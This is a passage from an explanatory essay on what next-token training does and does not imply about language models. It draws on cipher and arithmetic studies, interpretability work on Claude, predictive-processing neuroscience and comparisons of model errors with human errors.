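| Encoding a shift cipher | Probability of the text to encode | 21% | 11% |

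The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The second calculation is no harder, but the first uses the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is all over the internet.

Ignorance of spelling is unlikely to explain the models' cipher errors, even though the models lack direct access to letters. McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 words that are each encoded as a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 99.9%.

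The gap between 51% and 13% is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't reliably shifting letters when it answered, since that procedure would work equally well on both kinds of sentence. It doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't decode ciphers. McCoy and colleagues say they claim only that some cases are harder for models than others. They asked for answers directly, although they knew that prompting a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy considerably. They also left post-training out of their analysis because, they reasoned, pretraining is much longer and so probably shapes a model more.

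### Training for reasoning

A year later, OpenAI released o1. It had used rewards to train the model to work through problems in a chain of thought, which is intermediate text the model writes before its final answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version. If the effects came only from next-word prediction, this extra training might have removed them.

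The extra training reduced the effects but didn't remove them. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hid the chains of thought but disclosed their length, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks where they varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to write more hidden tokens when the answer was improbable.

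The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared at first. o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at the much rarer task of using the second letters. But scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference in difficulty, and o1 used far more tokens on the rare version. McCoy and colleagues therefore made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

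The Bayesian account can accommodate these results. Working step by step gives a model better evidence about the answer, so the prior influences the answer less. But probability can also influence the chain of thought, because the model writes that one token at a time too. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it might help to add a component that makes no probabilistic judgements, such as one that runs computer code. A three-line program can decode any shift cipher, however improbable the message.

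These accuracies are from 2023 and 2024 models and may not hold for today's. The acronym results also show why a fair test for the same bias in a stronger model would need items hard enough to produce mistakes. If the model gets everything right, no gap in accuracy can appear.

### Confidence and correctness

Next-token training rewards a model for matching text, so it is unclear whether the model's confidence in an answer is evidence that the answer is true. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, studied this in models that write out their reasoning. After each step, one can measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are on particular final answers and, separately, how much probability it gives to the right one.

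The two measures can move in opposite directions, so that a model becomes much more certain while becoming much less likely to be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model starts by giving the right answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.3 each. It then writes a bad line of algebra, after which it gives the right answer 0.1 and the wrong ones 0.85 and 0.05.

If the training text consists of good reasoning that leads to correct answers, a model that imitates it well will tend to become more certain as it gets closer to the truth. This need not happen when the training text is general internet text. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four sets of reasoning problems. In models that had only been pretrained, growing certainty did not reliably go with a higher probability for the right answer. The connection was generally stronger after post-training,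 and in a controlled experiment it emerged as the researchers trained a model on examples. It could weaken again when the problems were too hard for the model.

A model's training on next-token prediction is a fair reason not to take its confidence at face value. That reason is weaker if the model was also trained in a way that ties its reasoning to correct answers. In that case, it makes more sense to measure how often its confident answers are right.

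### Does better prediction mean greater ability?

The training objective is a guide to the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Developers also use it to judge how capable a model is overall, by measuring how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports log-perplexity (the average next-token loss) on OpenAI's internal code.

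The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. These differences look small. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 37% on average (using the geometric mean). A loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 40%, and 0.76 to about 47%.

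The average loss over all tokens can hide a large change in ability. Suppose one token in every thousand is the result of a hard calculation, and a model learns to do these calculations, so the probability it assigns to the right result rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2, but the average over all tokens falls by only about 0.002. A tiny improvement in the average could therefore come from an important new skill or from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

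This may partly explain why we can't predict from the loss which abilities a model will have. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more to emerge at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

Other evidence connects loss with ability. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023) followed a family of models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, through training. They found that loss strongly predicted how well a model could pick up 74 multiple-choice tasks from examples in its prompt, regardless of the model's size. Loss was a better guide to the models' behaviour than size or the amount of computation used in training.

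However, loss is a poor guide to what post-training adds. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

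Mowshowitz also doubts how much of the later jump in mathematics the lower loss explains, since many things about AI models tend to improve together over time. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because developers divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, divided into tokens the same way, and got 0.819.

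A low loss also doesn't guarantee accurate answers, an objection Google DeepMind researchers raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers either, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

### How Claude places a line break

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that appear along with something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit" or a sum that ends in 5. They call such a pattern a feature. Finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it, so they also intervene by changing the numbers while the model is running to see whether its output changes as expected.

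The study of line breaks that Alexander described is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. A person writing a card can see when a line is nearly full, but Claude can't see a page, and its tokens don't come labelled with their lengths.

In one of their examples, no line may be longer than 50 characters, and the current line ends with "also called" at 42 characters. If the sentence is about element 13, the next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the right next token is a line break. If the sentence is about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

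Gurnee and colleagues traced the following steps:

1. The model estimates how many characters are already in the line. Several attention heads (parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens) together produce an estimate based on the number of tokens since the last line break and an average length of about four characters. They then correct for unusually long or short tokens.
2. It estimates the maximum width from the lengths of earlier lines.
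3. It compares the two. The count and the width each correspond to a position on a curve, and an attention head rotates the curves so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width. One such head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances.
4. It compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict. If the word won't fit, a line break becomes more probable.

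To test the first step, Gurnee and colleagues erased the part of the model's activity that carried the character count. The model's loss rose sharply when the next token was a line break but changed little otherwise. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with the typical activity for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) similarly reports that removing three directions that contained the character count sharply increased errors in placing line breaks at every width tested.

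Gurnee and colleagues then used the mechanism to find a new way to mislead the model. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a point where it can make sense to start counting. They put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Some of the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break now also attended to the "@@". Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

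The training data helps explain this mistake, because "@@" matters in some of the text that models learn from. But nobody would have thought to test "@@" if they knew only the training objective. Gurnee and colleagues found the mistake by examining what else the counting heads do.

Even this detailed account has gaps. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it allows for uncertainty in its count. The simpler method they began with was also misleading. The model stores the character count along a twisting curve, but a linear formula can recover the count from the model's activity almost perfectly, which could suggest that the model stores it along a straight line. So being able to read information out of a network doesn't tell us what form the network uses it in.

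### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can plan even though it writes one token at a time. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" feature made comparisons such as "like a" more likely, because they lead naturally to an animal.

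When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it at the line break, the model wrote a line leading to that word instead. The intervention worked only at the line break, as we would expect if the model selects its rhyme there. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, though the results were not always good poetry.

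This is planning in a modest sense, because the model represents a word it has not yet written, and that representation influences the words it writes before it. A model that predicts one token at a time can therefore still look further ahead. Next-token training could produce such a mechanism because knowing how a line of verse is likely to end makes it easier to predict the words leading up to the ending.

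Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may have improvised the rest, or it may have planned those too and the method missed the features.

### Adding two numbers

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how the same model adds 36 and 59. Instead of carrying digits, as most people do on paper, Claude takes two routes at once. One produces a rough estimate, that the total is somewhere near 92. The other deals only with the last digits and uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. (Asked how it did the sum, the model described carrying the 1.)

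Claude does use a table, but it is a small one for single digits, much like the one children learn by heart, rather than the giant one that Millière and Rathkopf imagined. Claude combines the result with an estimate, so the same table can serve for many different sums.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998, as it should if it was using the feature to add.

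A memorised date would not have changed in that way, so this is good evidence that the model worked out the year by addition, although its task was only to predict the next token of a reference. The evidence covers one model and fairly small numbers, so it doesn't show how the model would handle twenty-digit sums, or that other models add in the same way.

A model can also work out an answer and remember it at the same time. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so we can't assume that the model only reasoned or only remembered.

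### What these methods can miss

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the technique that the poetry and addition studies depend on. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute for part of the network, built from features that are easier to label. They then graph which features influence which others in producing a particular output.

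The substitute only approximates the original model. In a test on a small model, the best version's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. For each text they study, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but the correction has no interpretation of its own, and matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. This makes the interventions an important check. The researchers carry them out on the original model, so a wrong graph will often lead to wrong predictions about their effects.

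The technique also takes the behaviour of the attention heads as given. It can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. For some tasks this would leave out the most important part. In the line-break study, attention heads compared the count with the width, so Gurnee and colleagues had to study those heads directly.

Interventions can also mislead. To make the model give a synonym for "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the relevant features to six times their normal strength. An effect at that strength shows that the features can control the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute without intervention.

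Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases they published capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When a well-designed intervention confirms a proposed mechanism, that is good evidence that the model has it, but failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one.

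### Which claims does the objective support?

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a new model can decode shift ciphers. If its developers trained it on next-token prediction, that suggests testing it on unusual shifts and improbable messages. If the model makes mistakes, they will probably be more common on those items, and its wrong answers will tend to be more probable text than the right ones. This forecast should take account of post-training and any tools the model can use, since a model that writes and runs a short program might make no mistakes at all.

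Claims about how often the model succeeds need evidence from behaviour. The tester would have to try many shifts and messages, and let the model work step by step before concluding that it can't do the task.

How the model succeeds is harder to establish. Consistent success with new shifts and nonsense messages would rule out simple memorisation, but it wouldn't show whether the model shifts letters one by one or uses some other general method. Researchers would need to find a mechanism and intervene on it to tell which.

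## Are human brains prediction machines too?

Many neuroscientists think that the human brain also learns by making predictions and correcting its mistakes. A defender of language models can therefore reply that "it's only a predictor" describes people too. The strength of this reply seems to depend on whether the theory is true and whether brains and language models predict in the same sense.

### Predictive processing

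The theory is called predictive processing or predictive coding. Its best-known advocates as a general account of the mind are the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals and uses the difference between prediction and signal to improve its model of the world. In a simpler picture of perception, signals flow from the eyes and ears into the brain, which works out what is there. Predictive processing adds a flow of predictions in the opposite direction.

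*Language Processing as Cue Integration* describes an influential computer model of vision that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built along these lines in 1999. In the model, higher levels send down predictions about the activity below them, and lower levels send up only the error, which is whatever the prediction got wrong. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* applies the scheme to speech, with sounds at the lowest level, then syllables, words and phrases, and meaning at the top. Suppose a friend says that she takes her tea with milk and honey. After "milk and", your higher levels may predict "sugar", so the lower levels predict a "sh" sound. When an "h" arrives instead, the error travels up and you revise your guess about the word.

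Not every error deserves the same response, since the signal itself may be unreliable. *Processing of Degraded Speech in Brain Disorders* explains that, on this theory, the brain gives more weight to errors from precise signals. A simple formula from statistics shows how that could work:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (signal − old estimate)

k lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the signal is more reliable than the expectation. Say you expect a suitcase to weigh 10 kg, and your arm signals 20 kg. If k is 0.8, your new estimate is 18 kg. If your arm is numb with cold and k is only 0.1, your new estimate is 11 kg. This update changes what you perceive now. If similar errors keep occurring, the brain also changes the connections that produced the prediction, so that it predicts better next time.

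This second kind of change resembles pretraining, which also reduces error through small adjustments and needs no labelled data. But pretraining scores a model only on predicting the next token, whereas a predictive brain would make predictions at every level, including predictions about signals that are arriving now.

Language models and predictive coding also use errors differently. Developers train a language model by working out how every parameter contributed to the error at the output. In predictive coding, each level learns from the errors close to it. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, report that earlier computer models built this way consistently failed to match standard deep networks in either performance or resemblance to the brain. Their own model learns from local errors, and its representations resemble activity in the human visual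 system at least as closely as those of established vision models. This removes one difficulty for the theory, but only for vision.

### How well supported is the theory?

There is good evidence that people's brains respond to how predictable things are. Researchers measure a word's surprisal, −ln p, where p is the word's probability in context. This is the same quantity as a language model's loss on one token. The review *Linguistics and human brain* reports that surprisal reliably predicts brain responses to language, including the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins.

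However, the N400 comes after the word, so it could reflect the effort of fitting an unexpected word into the sentence rather than a prediction made beforehand. Katherine DeLong and colleagues think comprehension probably involves both, and *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* quotes them with approval.

A much larger claim is that prediction is how the brain learns in general. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026), Antonello treats how the brain learns as an open question and predictive coding as one of the most prominent answers. Some versions of predictive coding are hard to test. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), Antonello and Huth find it plausible that the brain predicts abstract concepts rather than words, but they consider the idea vague because its supporters haven't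 said which measurements would prove it wrong.

It is reasonable to believe that brains predict, though prediction may not explain everything they do. Researchers have compared brains with language models most directly in studies of language.

### The case from brain recordings

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, gave 43 language models the same sentences and stories that people had read or heard while having their brain activity recorded. For each model, they used part of the data to fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal numbers, then tested the formula on the rest. Because brain recordings are noisy, they scored each model against an estimate of the best score any model could achieve.

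The best model, GPT-2 XL, reached nearly 100% of this ceiling on two of the three datasets and 32% on the third. Even on the most reliable dataset, the ceiling was a correlation of only 0.32 with the recordings, so a model could reach nearly 100% without reproducing most of what the scanner recorded. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to fit the brain better (a correlation of 0.44), whereas skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language.

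A correlation across models is indirect evidence about people, so *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) looked for the predictions themselves. The researchers first asked 50 people to guess each word of a 30-minute podcast from the words before it. People guessed 28% of the 5,113 words correctly, compared with the 6% they would have got by always answering "the". Each word's predictability for people correlated strongly (0.79) with its predictability for the language model GPT-2.

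Nine other people, who had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy, simply listened to the podcast. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word by a vector, a fixed list of numbers that reflects how people typically use the word. They could use a word's vector to predict some of the brain activity that occurred up to 800 milliseconds before the listeners heard the word begin. They concluded that the brain predicts upcoming words even when the listener hasn't been asked to.

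In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analysed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. They predicted the brain activity from GPT-2's internal numbers, then added information about words the listeners hadn't yet heard, which improved the fit by 23%. The improvement was largest when the added words reached eight words ahead, or about three seconds. Regions at the front of the brain seemed to predict further ahead than regions at the side. If this is right, people predict over longer spans and at more abstract levels than a model trained only to predict the next word.

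### Must a good match mean that both predict?

Antonello and Huth think these comparisons don't support predictive coding. They scanned five people listening to podcasts and compared the scans with 97 representations of the same words, taken from language models, translation systems and other programs. Like Schrimpf and colleagues, they found that representations that were better for predicting the next word also tended to fit the brain better, with a correlation of 0.85.

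They then tested a deliberately absurd alternative by measuring how useful each representation was for reconstructing the internal numbers of a program that translates English into German. This usefulness also correlated with fit to the brain, at 0.78. The earlier reasoning would imply that the listeners' brains were translating the podcasts into German, although none of the five spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth propose instead that some representations contain a lot of generally useful information about language, which helps with predicting words, translating them and modelling a brain, whatever the brain is doing.

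They also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but a middle layer matches brain activity better, and adding the last layer to the middle one didn't improve the fit. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, found the same pattern in six language models, where the layers that best matched brain activity were 40–70% of the way through. Those layers tended to have the most complex representations. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on brain recordings, the representations became more complex and carried more information about meaning. They conclude that brains and models resemble each other because both extract abstract meaning from words, and that next-word prediction may be only one of several tasks that lead a model to do this.

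As Antonello and Huth say, none of this is evidence that the brain doesn't predict. But two reanalyses from April 2026 further weaken the case that it does.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, whatever the person is reading. The original study had put sentences from the same passage in both the data used to fit the formula and the data used to test it, so a formula could score well just by picking up which passage a sentence came from. To show how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language and only treated neighbouring moments as similar. It predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better.

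When they held out whole passages instead, that model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. The link with next-word prediction was no longer significant among models that take context into account. Simple features, such as a sentence's position in its passage and the number of words per measurement, plus word vectors for one dataset, accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 XL had explained. Hadidi and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to the whole field, because studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict the next word better also fit the brain better.

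The other reanalysis concerns the brain signals before a word. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues point out that neighbouring words carry information about each other. For example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a formula given the vector for "Holmes" can estimate the brain activity half a second earlier, when the listener was hearing "Sherlock", even if the listener expected nothing.

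Schönmann and colleagues reproduced the main signs of prediction in brain recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Then they repeated the analysis with the sound of the narrator's voice in place of the brain activity. The upcoming word still "predicted" the earlier sound, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. A sound recording doesn't expect anything, so these signs can't by themselves show that a brain does. Schönmann and colleagues still believe, on other evidence, that people predict language. The result of the guessing experiment also still holds, but it shows only that people can predict words when asked, not that they always do.

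Other recent work finds similarities that prediction doesn't seem to explain. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the deeper a language model's layer, the later the activity it matches in Broca's area, a language region. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) tested whether this kind of match depends on how predictable the words are, and found that predictability alone could not account for it. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a stricter standard, requiring each apparent match to pass several tests at once, and none of 146 did. But because the requirements were so demanding and the data limited, that result doesn't show that no match exists.

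Even a perfect match would cover only part of the mind. Most of these studies examine the brain's language regions, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) stresses that the systems for language and reasoning can be separate in people. We might therefore understand sentences by predicting words but solve equations some other way.

### Are people "next-sense-datum predictors"?

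Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a person is a predictor of the next sense datum (the next piece of sight, sound or touch) on every level where an AI is a next-token predictor. He adds that an AI is also something more on the levels where a person is.

Alexander considers predictive coding the most powerful of the brain's learning methods. If you meet a tiger, the best way to predict what you are about to see and feel is to know that tigers pounce, so a brain that learns by prediction will acquire knowledge about tigers. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". (Alexander admits that this is oversimplified.) When the same person does a sum years later, she carries the one without trying to predict anything.

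Alexander is right to separate how a system learned from what it does now, but his claim about "every level" is harder to defend. It assumes that the brain learns mainly by prediction, which is the disputed part of the theory. It also leaves out that a language model's predictions become its output. When you listen to a friend, you may predict her next word, but you don't normally say it for her, and your reply is an action rather than a forecast of what you will hear. Under Friston's proposal, called active inference, people move by predicting the sensations of a movement and then making the prediction come true. This would bring brains and language models closer, but the parallel would then rest on an even more ambitious theory.

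Writers also line up the levels in different ways. Alexander compares pretraining with what a brain learns in a lifetime. The writer Robert Wright, in an interview with Yascha Mounk, compares it with both lifetime learning and evolution, because a new model starts without much that people inherit. Alexander calls his analogue "very close (not exact)" and leaves the differences between tokens and sense data for a later essay.

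### Differences that could matter

People can test their predictions by acting. Someone who wonders whether a door is locked can push it, and a baby can learn what happens to a spoon by dropping it repeatedly. A model in pretraining can't affect the text it reads. This could matter for learning about cause and effect, and for Shanahan's argument that beliefs need checking against the world. The limit doesn't apply to every finished system, however, because a model that runs code during post-training or in use sees the results of what it wrote.

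A brain also has a body to keep alive, whereas a language model doesn't need food or safety. This difference gives little reason to doubt that a model can add, but it is a serious reason to doubt that a model wants or feels anything, if wanting and feeling depend on having needs.

People also keep learning. A conversation leaves lasting changes in your brain, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed after its release unless somebody trains it again. The model can still use the text in front of it, and a product can save notes for later. People with severe amnesia form few lasting memories of new events but can still follow an argument, which suggests that a system can reason without learning continuously.

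The hardest difference to assess is between sense data and text. The light that reaches the eye isn't divided into objects, whereas text is already divided into words, and people have chosen what was worth writing down. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* adds that human language is structured in a way that makes the next token relatively easy to predict. A sceptic can fairly say that a language model starts from work that human minds have already done. This affects what we can infer from the model's success about its ability to make sense of an unfamiliar world. It doesn't show that the model understands nothing, because people also get most of their knowledge of history and distant countries from what others have written or said.

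### The opposite mistake

People impressed by the parallel may start to describe themselves wrongly. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) coins the title word for the "biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". He thinks chatbots make the belief tempting. We are used to treating fluent language as a sign of a human mind, so when a chatbot produces it, we may conclude that we think the way the chatbot does. The conclusion doesn't follow, because two systems can produce similar sentences in different ways.

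Capraro accepts some comparisons, since people do predict, imitate others and recombine what they have learned. The bias is treating these partial similarities as a complete account of the mind and leaving out the body, emotions, personal history and responsibility to other people. He also distinguishes LLMorphism from predictive processing, many versions of which give the body and action a central place.

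Capraro suggests the belief could do harm. A doctor who thinks of patients mainly as sources of text might miss that a patient who talks fluently looks much worse than last week. An employer who sees staff as producers of documents might find them easier to replace. He presents these as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

Capraro's point also weakens some arguments against machines. If similar sentences don't prove that two systems work alike, then a difference in how they work doesn't prove that only one of them has a capacity. For example, the network can add even though it doesn't carry digits as people do. Alexander avoids the mistake Capraro describes, because he argues from a theory of learning and not from the way chatbots talk. But a reader who concluded from his essay that people are just language models would be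 making that mistake.

### What the parallel can prove

Hussain and colleagues use predictive theories of the brain as a test of consistency. They ask whether people might also lack genuine cognition if a simple predictive objective is enough to rule it out.

A sceptic could answer that predictive coding may be false, and the evidence does leave that open. But if neuroscientists proved that the brain learns entirely by reducing its prediction errors, we would conclude that we had found out how people come to think, and hardly anybody would decide that people had never thought. We therefore already accept that something could learn by prediction and still think. So whether or not the theory is true, we can't infer that a machine has no cognition just because it is a predictor. The sceptic can still argue from a difference between machines and people, such as the lack of a body, but the argument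 would then rest on that difference, and calling the machine a predictor wouldn't strengthen it.

The parallel between brains and language models also doesn't show that the models think. An old phone keyboard that suggests the next word from a table of common word pairs is a predictor too, and it doesn't think. If people are predictors who think, they think because of what their brains have learned to do in order to predict, and a language model may or may not have learned to do anything similar.

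## Which complaints about language models also apply to people?

Besides objecting that language models are predictors, critics say that they state falsehoods with confidence, give stock answers to questions nobody asked, repeat what they have memorised, and can't explain how they reached an answer. These four complaints are sometimes true of people too. Other complaints, such as that a model has no body, describe real differences between models and people, and the dispute is about which capacities those differences affect.

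### How to test a complaint

Anyone can apply the consistency standard to a complaint in five steps:

1. Name the capacity that the model is supposed to lack.
2. Name the feature of the model that is supposed to rule it out.
3. Ask whether people have that feature too, describing people and the model at the same level.
4. If people have it, either drop the complaint or accept that people lack the capacity as well.
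5. If people don't have it, explain why the difference matters to this particular capacity.

Some people complain that a model only multiplies numbers, whereas a person weighs reasons. This complaint fails at step 3 because it compares the model's implementation with a much more abstract description of the person.

Psychologists already follow step 4 when they study people. People often judge that two things are more likely to both be true than one of them is, which is impossible. Psychologists conclude from this error, called the conjunction fallacy, that people use a shortcut in some situations. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody concludes from it that people can't judge such probabilities at all.

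Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Hussain and colleagues warn that a model's errors can look so elementary that they seem to discredit it, while we may overlook our own fallacies or think them unimportant. "People do it too" is also a poor reply if the model makes the error far more often than people do.

### Confident falsehoods

Language models sometimes assert falsehoods without noticing, which people call hallucination. For example, a chatbot may invent a court case and describe it as confidently as a real one. Some people conclude from this that the model doesn't know anything.

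Psychologists can reliably produce something similar in people. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", that leaves out the obvious word "sleep". Many later remember, often confidently, that "sleep" was on the list. The usual explanation is that reading the related words also activates "sleep" in memory.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave twelve such lists to six open models and then asked which words had appeared. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The figure for people comes from an earlier study that de Langis and colleagues cite.

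| | Accepted the missing theme word | Accepted other words not on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | not given |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 20.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 (72 billion parameters) | 0% | 0% |

People did far worse than any of the models on the word lists, but the comparison is unfair to people because they had to remember the lists, while the models still had them in their input when they answered. De Langis and colleagues call the comparison inherently flawed. Lin distinguishes between information stored in a model's parameters and information in its input, and the word lists test only the model's use of its input. A model that invents a court case is usually relying on its parameters, so a good score on the word lists is weak evidence that it won't invent one.

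A model can wrongly accept a statement because its parts are familiar, even when it has been given the facts. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a long list of facts that each placed an object in a location, then asked about new combinations of the same objects and locations. When each object and location had appeared in only one fact, the model wrongly accepted 17% of the new combinations. When each had appeared in twenty, it accepted 53%, although it still recognised nearly all the real facts. People also get worse at recognising a fact as they learn more facts about the same things.

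People confidently report things that never happened and still know a great deal, so confident falsehoods alone can't show that a model knows nothing. Such falsehoods are a good reason to check its work, though. A lawyer can look up every case a chatbot cites without first deciding whether the chatbot knows anything.

### Answering a more familiar question

When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two. They know it was Noah but don't notice the wrong name. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) explains that many people also miss the error when a question calls the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, but are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse. This suggests that people accept a word when its meaning is roughly right.

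Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 50 new questions of this kind for *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The trick fooled 64% of people, and it fooled GPT-3 72% of the time, even though follow-up questions showed that GPT-3 knew the relevant facts. GPT-4 then answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 26% for people. Both models are now outdated, but the results show how quickly a complaint can go out of date, since this one applied about equally to GPT-3 and people but mainly to people by the time of GPT-4.

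Hagendorff and colleagues also ask whether giving the tempting answer is always a fault. A listener who overlooks a small slip and answers what the speaker probably meant keeps the conversation going.

Models have had more trouble with an old riddle about a surgeon. A father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models kept giving this answer when testers changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash, or stated that the surgeon was a man. Some users took this as proof that models can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues think the cause is much the same as in the Moses question, where the wording also leads too quickly to a learned answer. They accept that people may be less vulnerable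 to this riddle.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a larger scale with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 30 riddles and changed each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the riddle no longer needs a clever answer.

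| | Genuine riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
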